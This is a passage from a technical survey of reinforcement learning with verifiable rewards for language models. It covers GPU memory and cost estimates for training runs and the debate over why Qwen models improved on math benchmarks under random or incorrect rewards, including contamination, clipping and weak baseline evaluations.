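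RLVR also needs a copy of the model to generate rollouts, and often a frozen reference copy. For a 32-billion-parameter model, training takes 512 GB of memory and each extra copy takes 64 GB, for a total of 640 GB with both copies. This is consistent with the statement in the appendix that full-parameter reinforcement learning at this size can need over 600 GB.

| Parameters | Memory for full fine-tuning, at 16 GB per billion | 80 GB GPUs for reinforcement learning with adapters |
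|---|---|---|
| 1–3 billion | 16–48 GB | 1 |
| 7–14 billion | 112–224 GB | 2–4 |
| 32 billion or more | 512 GB or more | 4–8 |

The last column assumes low-rank adapters, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Jiang and colleagues describe these numbers as approximate community guidance, and the numbers are not fully consistent. The same appendix lists reinforcement learning with adapters at 15 to 25 GB per billion parameters, which would mean three to five GPUs for a 14-billion-parameter model.

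The memory figures in the middle column help explain why very small models are popular. Training every weight of a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 24 GB, which fits on one mid-range card with room for the rollouts. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB before rollouts are included, so a group has to split it across several GPUs.

### Why generation takes most of the time

A model generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For each one, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory to do a fairly small amount of arithmetic. Updating the model is more efficient because the answer is already complete, so the GPU can process all of its tokens together.

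Long answers slow generation further. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has written, so fewer rollouts fit in memory at once when answers are longer. In a simple set-up, the update also has to wait for the longest rollout in the batch, while GPUs that have finished shorter ones sit idle.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, timed each part of a GRPO run that trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics:

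| Phase | Share of run time (%) |
|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 72.9 |
| Updating the model | 12.7 |
| Recomputing the probabilities of the sampled tokens | 5.5 |
| Copying new weights to the generator | 1.3 |
| Everything else | 7.6 |

The run took just under three hours on eight Ascend 910B processors and produced 12,800 rollouts in 100 steps. It limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so generation would probably take an even larger share of a run with answers of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens.

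Generating fewer rollouts does not speed up training proportionally. Chen and colleagues' method uses one rollout per problem instead of eight, but it made mathematics training on Qwen3-8B only 1.21 times faster. The method needs extra computation to score each rollout, and the eight rollouts it replaces would have run largely in parallel. Another way to save time is to keep GPUs from waiting. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of dividing the work and found much better efficiency when some GPUs generated rollouts continuously while others updated the model.

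### The price of one run

In one of their experiments, He, Ye and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distillation on the DeepScaleR problems. They used eight H200s, a high-end Nvidia GPU, for about five days:

$$8 \times 5 \times 24 = 960 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The run had 2,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts each, or about two million rollouts. Answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens in the first half of the run and 16,000 in the second, a schedule taken from DeepScaleR. The run's 960 H200-hours would cost $2,880 at an assumed $3 per hour, though rental prices vary by provider and contract.

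Training cost rises with model size, though not quite in proportion. He and colleagues' 600-step run took 1,280 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model and about 832 on a 4-billion-parameter one. If GPU-hours kept growing by the same factor with each doubling in size, the same run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the size DAPO used, would take about 3,000 GPU-hours. If they grew in proportion to size, it would take 5,120. At $3 per GPU-hour, one run would cost roughly $9,000 to $15,000. This estimate is for a 600-step run, and DAPO's own cost may have been quite different.

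### What published costs include

Some projects reported much lower costs. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, trained the Open-RS models for $42 and compared this with thousands of dollars for earlier models such as DeepScaleR. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, reported a cost of $9 for their best model. Both projects started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues used.

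| Project | Model size | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, best checkpoint | 1.5B | $9 | $8 of training and $1 of evaluation |
| Tina, whole study | 1.5B | $526 | $396 of training and $130 of evaluation |
| TinyZero | 3B | Under $30 | A small replication on the Countdown game |
| Open-RS | 1.5B | $42 | Training on four A40 GPUs, with a 24-hour limit |
| ProRL | 1.5B | 16,000 GPU-hours | One long training effort, about 2,000 steps |
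| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B | 100,000 H800-hours | Reinforcement learning, without pretraining |
| Scaling study, largest run | 8B | 100,000 GB200-hours | One run |
| Scaling study, total | Mostly 8B | Over 400,000 GB200-hours | All the experiments |

The figures for Nvidia's ProRL and for R1-Zero come from Khatri and colleagues, who ran the scaling study in the last two rows. GPU-hours on different chips are not equivalent, since a GB200 does far more work in an hour than an A40.

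Tina's headline figure of $9 is the cost of reproducing the best checkpoint when the settings and stopping point are already known. The whole study, listed in Tina's other row, cost 58 times as much, even though Wang and colleagues avoided a broad search by taking most settings from earlier projects. For two of their five main models, they spent more on testing checkpoints ($17) than on training ($15).

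The cost figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter projects also exclude their starting checkpoint. DeepSeek had already paid for R1 and the distillation, which produced most of the models' ability. The checkpoint scored 82.6 per cent on MATH-500 in Wang and colleagues' tests before they trained it.

### How budgets shaped the experiments

Researchers with little money used smaller models, shorter answers and fewer training steps. The table includes *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which came from a team at Meta with more hardware than the university groups had.

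| Study | Processors | Model size | Rollouts per problem | Token limit | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and Ngo | 4 A40 | 1.5B | 6 | 3,584–4,096 | Up to 500 |
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO runs | 8 Ascend 910B | 1.7B–8B | 8 | 1,024 for mathematics | 100 |
| He and colleagues, distilled model | 8 H200 | 1.5B | 8 | About 8,000, then 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues, main runs | 8–32 H200 | 1.5B–7B | 12–16 | 8,192 or 20,480 | 150–320 |
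| Khatri and colleagues, largest run | GB200s | 8B | 16 | About 14,000 | 7,400 |

Tina needed even less hardware than Open-RS, using two L40S GPUs that rented for about $1 an hour each in April 2025. The hardware used in published experiments is only indirect evidence of what academics had available. Groups with too little hardware to finish a study would be missing from it.

Dang and Ngo explain how their hardware determined the design of their experiments. Four A40 GPUs limited them to six rollouts at a time and 4,096 tokens per answer. One pass through their first dataset would have taken about 1,500 steps, but a 24-hour limit stopped training at 500.

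The short token limit probably affected the results. Accuracy on a set of 2023 competition problems rose from 63 to 70 per cent within 100 steps, then fell below 60 per cent after step 200, as the model began to produce unreadable text and switch languages. Many responses reached the limit before the model gave a final answer. Mixing in easier problems raised peak accuracy to 80 per cent, but it again declined after 150 to 200 steps.

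He and colleagues trained this study's starting checkpoint for 2,000 steps with a higher token limit, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 29.3 to 42.2 per cent. The early collapse was therefore clearly not a fixed property of the model, and it does not show that reinforcement learning stops helping small models after a hundred steps. The token limit may not be the whole reason for the difference, because they also used a different algorithm.

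Chen and colleagues had a similar problem. In their timed run, 41.6 per cent of the training answers hit the 1,024-token limit. In 47.7 per cent of the recorded groups, all the answers received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. The models they used to compare methods were trained with the same short limit but tested with one of 38,912 tokens.

They also trained each method with only one random seed, which makes small differences between methods hard to trust. Using three seeds would triple the training bill, so extra seeds are easy to cut.

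Sampling fewer rollouts per problem, a common way to economize, seems to do little harm. When Khatri and colleagues varied the number per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed, the results hardly changed.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether a method that wins a short comparison would also win a long one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 aside to measure progress, and fitted a curve to the pass rate R after C GPU-hours:

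$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the method has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs.

A method can have a low ceiling but reach it quickly. Suppose two methods start at 20 per cent and have B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, the second a ceiling of 60 per cent and a midpoint of 3,000:

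| GPU-hours | First method (%) | Second method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| 5,000 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 16,000 | 48.2 | 53.7 |

A group that could afford 1,000 GPU-hours would recommend the wrong method for anyone with more than 5,000.

Reversals like this happened in the real experiments. Small batches looked better at first, but larger ones overtook them. Raising the answer limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A small budget favours small batches and short answers, and the short runs it allows also make those choices look better.

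Many other choices made little difference to the ceiling. Three ways of scaling the advantages performed about equally well, although researchers had proposed several changes to this part of GRPO. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so smaller differences mean little.

A method's rank can change with the rest of the recipe as well as with the amount of compute. In the first round of tests, replacing DAPO's loss function (the formula that turns advantages into an update) with the newer CISPO raised the ceiling substantially. In the final recipe, switching back to DAPO's loss gave a similar ceiling and only slowed progress toward it.

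The fitted curves predicted longer runs of stable methods well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the 100,000-hour run. In principle, a researcher could use such curves to find the better method without completing the full run. But the fits generally excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because including early results made them unstable. The 8-billion-parameter runs by He and colleagues ended at around 1,280 GPU-hours, so a whole academic experiment at that model size can fall within the excluded period.

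The study is also narrow, as is usual in the field. Nearly all of it concerns mathematics, with one joint run on mathematics and code, and most of the comparisons used a single 8-billion-parameter model.

### Companies with more money made similar choices

Small budgets do not seem to explain the convergence, because richer groups made the same choices. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, produced DAPO, and the Chinese AI developer StepFun produced Open-Reasoner-Zero. Both companies could afford to train a 32-billion-parameter model with full reinforcement learning, and both chose Qwen2.5-32B and trained it mainly on mathematics.

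Two studies by Meta researchers also used mathematics. Khatri and colleagues did so despite having an enormous budget, though the larger of their two models was Meta's own Llama 4 Scout. Zhu and colleagues had up to 32 H200 GPUs and ran their main experiments on Qwen models and mostly mathematical problems, even though Meta makes Llama. They used a Llama model for one of their follow-up tests.

Budgets explain the scale of the experiments much better than the choice of model family or subject. Companies moved from models with 1.5 billion parameters to models with 32 billion, but stayed with Qwen. ProRL used some of its larger budget to add code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following to the mathematics, but it too started from DeepSeek's small distilled Qwen model.

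Cost may still have kept researchers away from some subjects. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three kinds of task, using 100 steps and four problems per step for each:

| Task | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Programming | 13.2 |
| Mathematics | 22.4 |
| ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores | 451.9 |

An ALFWorld attempt can last 50 turns of up to 4,096 tokens each, so the run cost twenty times as much as one on mathematics. That gave small groups a good financial reason to avoid such tasks, but cost doesn't explain why they would prefer mathematics to programming, which was cheaper here. The difficulty of preparing reliable tests for code is a better explanation.

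Large companies must also economise, because they pay for many experiments before settling on a final one. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the longest run used less than a quarter of the total GPU-hours. A model that learns quickly and a checker that costs nothing save any group money on every trial.

The companies probably had other reasons to pick Qwen2.5-32B that had little to do with the price of GPUs. DeepSeek had published a score for that model that the companies could try to beat, and outsiders could download the model to reproduce their work.

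### Cheaper training by 2026

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) has made the memory limit less severe. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers. With a rank of 64, it adjusts about 524,000. The optimizer needs to store averages only for the numbers being adjusted, which removes most of the 16 GB per billion parameters.

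Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Thinking Machines Lab which found that adapters of rank 1 could match full training in reinforcement learning. Their own analysis suggests that this works because a small correction can approximate the changes reinforcement learning makes, "at least in the short run". In the models they examined, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for fine-tuning on examples. The changes also tended to fall outside the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effect.

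PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest directions in the model's weights, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA in tests, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates.

Tina's best checkpoint, trained with LoRA, solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. In the same tests, DeepScaleR, whose developers trained every parameter, solved 11, and the checkpoint both models started from solved 7. The two-problem lead is too small to show that LoRA is better than full training, but LoRA was evidently good enough to reach a comparable score.

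Adapters save much less time than memory, because the full model still has to generate every rollout. In a run where Chen and colleagues used adapters, generation took 72.9 per cent of the time. Adapters let a group train a larger model on the GPUs it has, but long answers and thousands of training steps remain expensive.

Hosted training services remove the need to own or manage GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab launched one, Tinker, in October 2025. Customers write the training loop and the reward function, and the company's machines generate the rollouts and update an adapter. Since adapters are small, many customers can share one copy of a large base model. Customers still pay for every token and can train only the models the service offers.

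## Training results that appeared on Qwen but not on other models

Most open RLVR studies trained only Qwen models, so they could not show whether a gain came from the training method or from something peculiar to Qwen. Several well-known results from 2025 turned out to depend heavily on which model was trained. In one, researchers raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points with rewards that did not depend on its answers.

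### Training with the wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems and varied only the reward rule. Each step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, and a run took about a day on eight A100 GPUs.

The published gains changed from version to version. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the co-authors, gave the first set on 27 May 2025. An early abstract, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote in a critique of the work, had a second set, and the version of 12 June a third. All are gains on MATH-500 in percentage points:

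| Reward | What earns it | 27 May | Early abstract | 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the stored answer | 24.6 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 23.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| One example | A correct answer to a single, endlessly repeated problem | 21.4 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Incorrect label | Matching the majority answer, on problems where it is wrong | 21.2 | 24.6 | 24.1 |
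| Random | A coin flip | 15.8 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything at all in a LaTeX answer box | 19.8 | 16.4 | 13.8 |

The abstract of the February 2026 revision repeats the June figures for correct and random rewards. Strikingly, every reward helped. The order of the lower rows means little, because it depends on when a run stops. In the June version, the format reward led the random one after 150 steps (71.4 against 65.0 per cent) but trailed it after 300.

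Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding each rollout at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5, and the score still rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one of the 1,024 rollouts in a step receives a reward. When no rollout ever received a reward, the model did not change, as expected from the GRPO formula.

Incorrect labels can still provide a useful training signal. Many are close to the right answer, and a rollout has to reach a definite answer before it can match one. Some may even be right. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (not the Meta team) in which 16.4 per cent of the labels built from a model's wrong answers were correct.

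The pattern held on AIME 2024, where rewarding correct answers added 15.3 points and random rewards added 10.2. On AIME 2025, which came out after all the models in the study, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers did clearly better.

Shao and colleagues then trained eight other models with the same rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved with all the non-random rewards. Two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved when rewarded for correct answers or for matching the majority vote, which is often correct, but not with the other rewards. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have reported a large improvement from a reward that contained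 no information.

### One example, or no labels

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, that Qwen needed very little data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied to fill the batch, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on all 1,209 problems from which they had picked that one produced the same score.

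Training on almost any single problem gave a gain of 30 points or more, except for problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward. The problems that worked were ordinary and did not need to be hard. One asks for the speed of the wind on a sail. Its stored answer is 12.8, although the true value is about 12.7, and the model already answered 12.7 in 57.8 per cent of 128 attempts before training. Training on this problem could therefore hardly teach the model any new mathematics.

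The model soon solved its one training problem nearly every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Eventually it answered the training problem with long stretches of multilingual gibberish around the correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some of the single problems, and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set, to corrected answer formatting.

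Wang and colleagues also report substantial improvement on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the gains from one-example training are not limited to Qwen. Shao and colleagues tried it on their ten models and found few gains outside the Qwen family. But they used a problem that Wang and colleagues had chosen with a Qwen model, left out a term that encourages varied answers, and plotted only 100 steps. Those differences mattered even on Qwen, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8 per cent in their run, against 71.2 per cent for the checkpoint Wang and colleagues released. The failures Shao and colleagues saw on Llama are therefore weak evidence against the earlier result.

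Other groups trained models without stored answers. TTRL (Zuo et al.) uses the model's own majority answer as the label, updates it as training proceeds, and trains on the test questions themselves. This label is informative if the model's most common answer is usually right. Agarwal et al. and Prabhudesai et al. instead rewarded the model for confidence, meaning low entropy (little variety in what it might write next). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that such methods produced large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sometimes matching training with labels, but failed to transfer to Llama or OLMo.

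Wang and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4 points without any reward, using a training term that increases entropy. Researchers had therefore improved models in the same family both by making them more confident and by making them less confident. It is unlikely that both changes teach mathematics. The models probably already had mathematical ability that was easy to recover through many different changes to training.

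### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues looked for the existing behaviour that the training had recovered. They found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program as part of its answer on 65 per cent of MATH-500 problems, though it had no means of running one. It then wrote the program's output itself, often accurately. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote the code, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly concluded that the answer was 3√13.

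The model's answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time when they included code and 28.0 per cent when they didn't. Training with any of the spurious rewards made code more common, and with random rewards it reached 95.6 per cent of answers. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3 per cent of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from prose to code.

To test whether the code caused the improvement, they made every answer begin with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, with no training at all. These are the MATH-500 scores:

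| Model | Normal (%) | Opening with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 7.8 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, compared with the 21.4 points it had gained from training with random rewards. By contrast, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2 per cent of its answers but did worse with code than without it. Problems where it stopped using code accounted for 93.9 per cent of its gain from training.

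An instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model wrote code 98 per cent of the time, which hurt its performance, and training with format or incorrect-label rewards lowered its score. When Shao and colleagues withheld those rewards from any answer containing the word "python", the same model gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively. Whether a nearly meaningless reward helped depended on the model's existing habits and which of them the reward reinforced.

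The model's use of code explains only part of these gains, however. With the same ban on Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Rewarding the model just for not repeating itself also raised its score.

### Whether clipping amplifies the habit

Random rewards don't depend on whether a response contains code, so something else has to push the model towards writing it. A rollout's advantage is zero on average under these rewards, and without clipping the average update is zero too. Shao and colleagues proposed that the push comes from clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move. With ε at 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2 times the token's previous probability. For a token at 0.85 that is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. A token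 at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. They argued that, over many updates, the model therefore drifts towards whatever it already tended to write.

In their runs, random rewards gave a gain of about 21 points with clipping and no reliable gain without it. But results were erratic with clipping switched off, and some of those runs also reached high scores. Two other ways of avoiding clipping gave steadier results, but they also used one-eighth as many updates.

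*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment that December with the same model, data and main settings, and found nearly the opposite. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. The researchers calculated that the ordinary part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small to teach the model anything.

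That calculation is not decisive, because under random rewards the ordinary part of the update points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel out, whereas even a small bias would accumulate if it always pointed the same way. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence, because clipping cannot have caused their improvement. Shao and colleagues nevertheless kept clipping as their explanation in the 2026 revision, and stated it more firmly than in the June version, which had left the exact mechanism to future work. The two groups still disagree about what happens when clipping is off, and their results are so erratic that each would need many more runs to settle it.

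Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowered entropy, which rose without it. Scores could improve in either case, so lower entropy does not explain the gains. When they trained on harder problems from past AIME exams instead, entropy minimisation through clipping no longer helped, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving.

### Whether Qwen had memorised the benchmark

Wu and colleagues suspected contamination. They gave each model the first 60 per cent of a benchmark problem and checked whether it could produce the rest word for word. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", from a shorter version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then answered it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question. These are the percentages of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60 per cent:

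| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC, 83 problems | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the models, the figures were 2 and 1 per cent. Mathematical skill doesn't let a model guess the exact wording of the missing half of a question, so Qwen's training text must have contained many of these problems. The contamination matches the pattern of the spurious gains, which were large on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 but mostly vanished on AIME 2025.

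Showing that memorisation produced the gains is harder. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these expressions and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards improved the model steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The researchers concluded that memorisation, not strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500.

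The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Long decimal arithmetic differs from contest problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The two rewards also worked differently. The model could hardly ever match such precise answers exactly, so the correct reward had to give partial credit for close answers, while the random reward remained all or nothing. A new set of contest problems would have made a cleaner comparison.

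Qwen may also have learned to solve particular types of benchmark question without memorizing the exact answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, but stopped writing code when they told the same problem as a different story. Interconnects suggested that Alibaba had trained the model on synthetic questions that kept the benchmark's wording but used different numbers. Such questions would teach the model the methods without the answers, but nobody outside Alibaba can check whether Alibaba did so.

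### Looking for the memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the network. They tracked the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, over 150 steps of training on incorrect labels. On MATH-500, perplexity fell for the correct answers but rose for the problem and answer together. In Llama and OLMo both rose, as one would expect if bad rewards were simply damaging the model.

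They then copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to see which layers were responsible for the improvement. Copying from layers up to 20 recovered much of the accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply from layer 21. In their interpretation, the model retrieves a stored answer in layers 18 to 20, and the later layers adapt to the result. They also report that scaling particular neurons could strengthen or suppress the effect.

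These experiments show where the change occurs more clearly than they show what it is. Yan and colleagues counted a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so this group would also include questions the model newly solved by using code or by boxing its answer properly. Llama is an awkward control for the copying test because spurious rewards had not improved it, so there was little accuracy to recover.

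One result in the same paper suggests that memorization was not the only cause. Qwen also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes these gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

### Whether strong models gain from noise

Chen and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that a model benefits from random rewards if it is already good at the training problems. Their main evidence is the version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Trained on random rewards without clipping, it went from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the run broke down around step 150. With clipping it made a comparable gain. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, also improved early in training on AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not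 make similar gains, although its training data may have contained the benchmark.

So the effect is not confined to Qwen's base models. But the distilled Llama is an odd choice for testing whether training improves reasoning, because DeepSeek had reported 89.1 per cent for it on MATH-500 before this training, with a much higher limit on answer length. Even after the gain, it scored well below that. Chen and colleagues capped its answers at 8,192 tokens in the clipped run, so the training may have taught it to finish within the limit. They also acknowledge signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama base model and the teacher model, which makes the distilled Llama a poor choice for ruling contamination out.

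Their theory starts from the credit that correct rollouts lose when the rewards are random. If n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when half of them are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less from bad rewards, which fits the smoother training that Chen and colleagues saw in stronger models. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two rollouts are correct. And the expected loss exactly equals the credit that a perfect checker would have given, so on average these rewards don't favour correct answers, however strong the model. The theory can explain why noise does a strong model little harm, but not why the model improves.

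### Identical coin flips on two OLMo checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model from its answers. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from just after it, when the developers had added 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen and task-focused text. They had each checkpoint answer a set of newly generated arithmetic problems, gave the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same answers with the same rewards. They did this 16 times for each combination:

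| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many of the rewarded answers are correct, but that number was the same for both checkpoints, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

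In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A slightly later checkpoint rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent on real problems if the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. When the whole prompt was random tokens, it never got above 23 per cent. The instruction was apparently enough to bring out useful behaviour, which the coin flips sometimes strengthened by chance.

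A typical run gained only a few points, while a rare one gained far more. This gap may partly reconcile the results with those of Shao and colleagues, who saw almost no gain from random rewards on OLMo 2. The finished model was also tested on harder problems.

These experiments rule out any single explanation for all the gains. Memorisation doesn't explain gains on new problems, nor can correct rollouts explain why models that learn from identical rollouts differ. Contamination still best explains why Qwen's gains were much larger on MATH-500 than on AIME 2025. Most of the evidence fits a broader explanation, that random updates sometimes bring out abilities the model already has but does not use by default, including writing code, following a format and recalling an answer. Qwen2.5-Math had an unusual amount of this unused ability on the benchmarks that researchers commonly used.

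### How low the starting scores were

Chandak and colleagues raised a simpler objection, that most of the papers they checked reported much too low a score for the untrained model. They compared the untrained models' scores in seven popular papers, including those on spurious rewards and one-example training and three that rewarded confidence, with scores from the Qwen team or a standardised evaluation. In several papers, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Better prompts, worked examples or recommended sampling settings would have achieved as much as the training did.

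The standardised figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was 64.3 per cent, while Shao and colleagues used 49.4 per cent. A reader replied that 49 per cent looked believable because the Qwen team had published only 55.4 per cent on MATH. Chandak and colleagues answered that the 55.4 per cent was for the full MATH benchmark, and that two other papers had also found about 64 per cent on MATH-500.

The reader's better objection was that a more generous evaluation might raise every score by 15 points, before and after training, and leave the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that they should ideally have retested the trained models, but as far as they knew, the teams had not released them. In the end, the reader thought the seven papers had given too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

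An appendix to the June version of *Spurious Rewards* helps to settle the point. Shao and colleagues had tested the untrained model with several prompts, one of which was Latin placeholder text with no connection to mathematics. With the default prompt, the trained model reached 70.8 per cent after random rewards and 78.5 per cent after correct ones. The gains shrink quickly when one subtracts a better starting score:

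| How the untrained model got its score | Score (%) | Gain left for random rewards | Gain left for correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt | 63.2 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Answer opening with Python | 64.4 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 |

The subtraction would be unfair if better prompts raised scores after training as much as they raised scores before it. But when Shao and colleagues trained with the default prompt, the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt and a third prompt, the models finished at similar levels. A better prompt therefore mainly raised the starting score. Measured from that higher starting score, most of the gain from random rewards disappears, while about half of the gain from correct rewards remains. Wu and colleagues found much the same with Qwen's chat template, where most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent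 gain only brought it back to its performance without the template.

Oertell and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation.

### A model with open training data

The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. If random rewards work nearly as well as the new method, the method deserves little credit. Researchers who see this result on Qwen still can't tell whether contamination caused it, because Alibaba has not released the pretraining text.

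The Allen Institute for AI made that check possible by publishing Olmo 3's pretraining data along with the model. Part of the project, RL-Zero, follows the R1-Zero recipe with open training problems in mathematics, code and other areas. The developers filtered those problems against both the pretraining data and the benchmarks. To test further for contamination, they trained the base model with random rewards. Its benchmark scores did not improve, although correct rewards raised them substantially. The developers took this as a sign that the filtering had worked.

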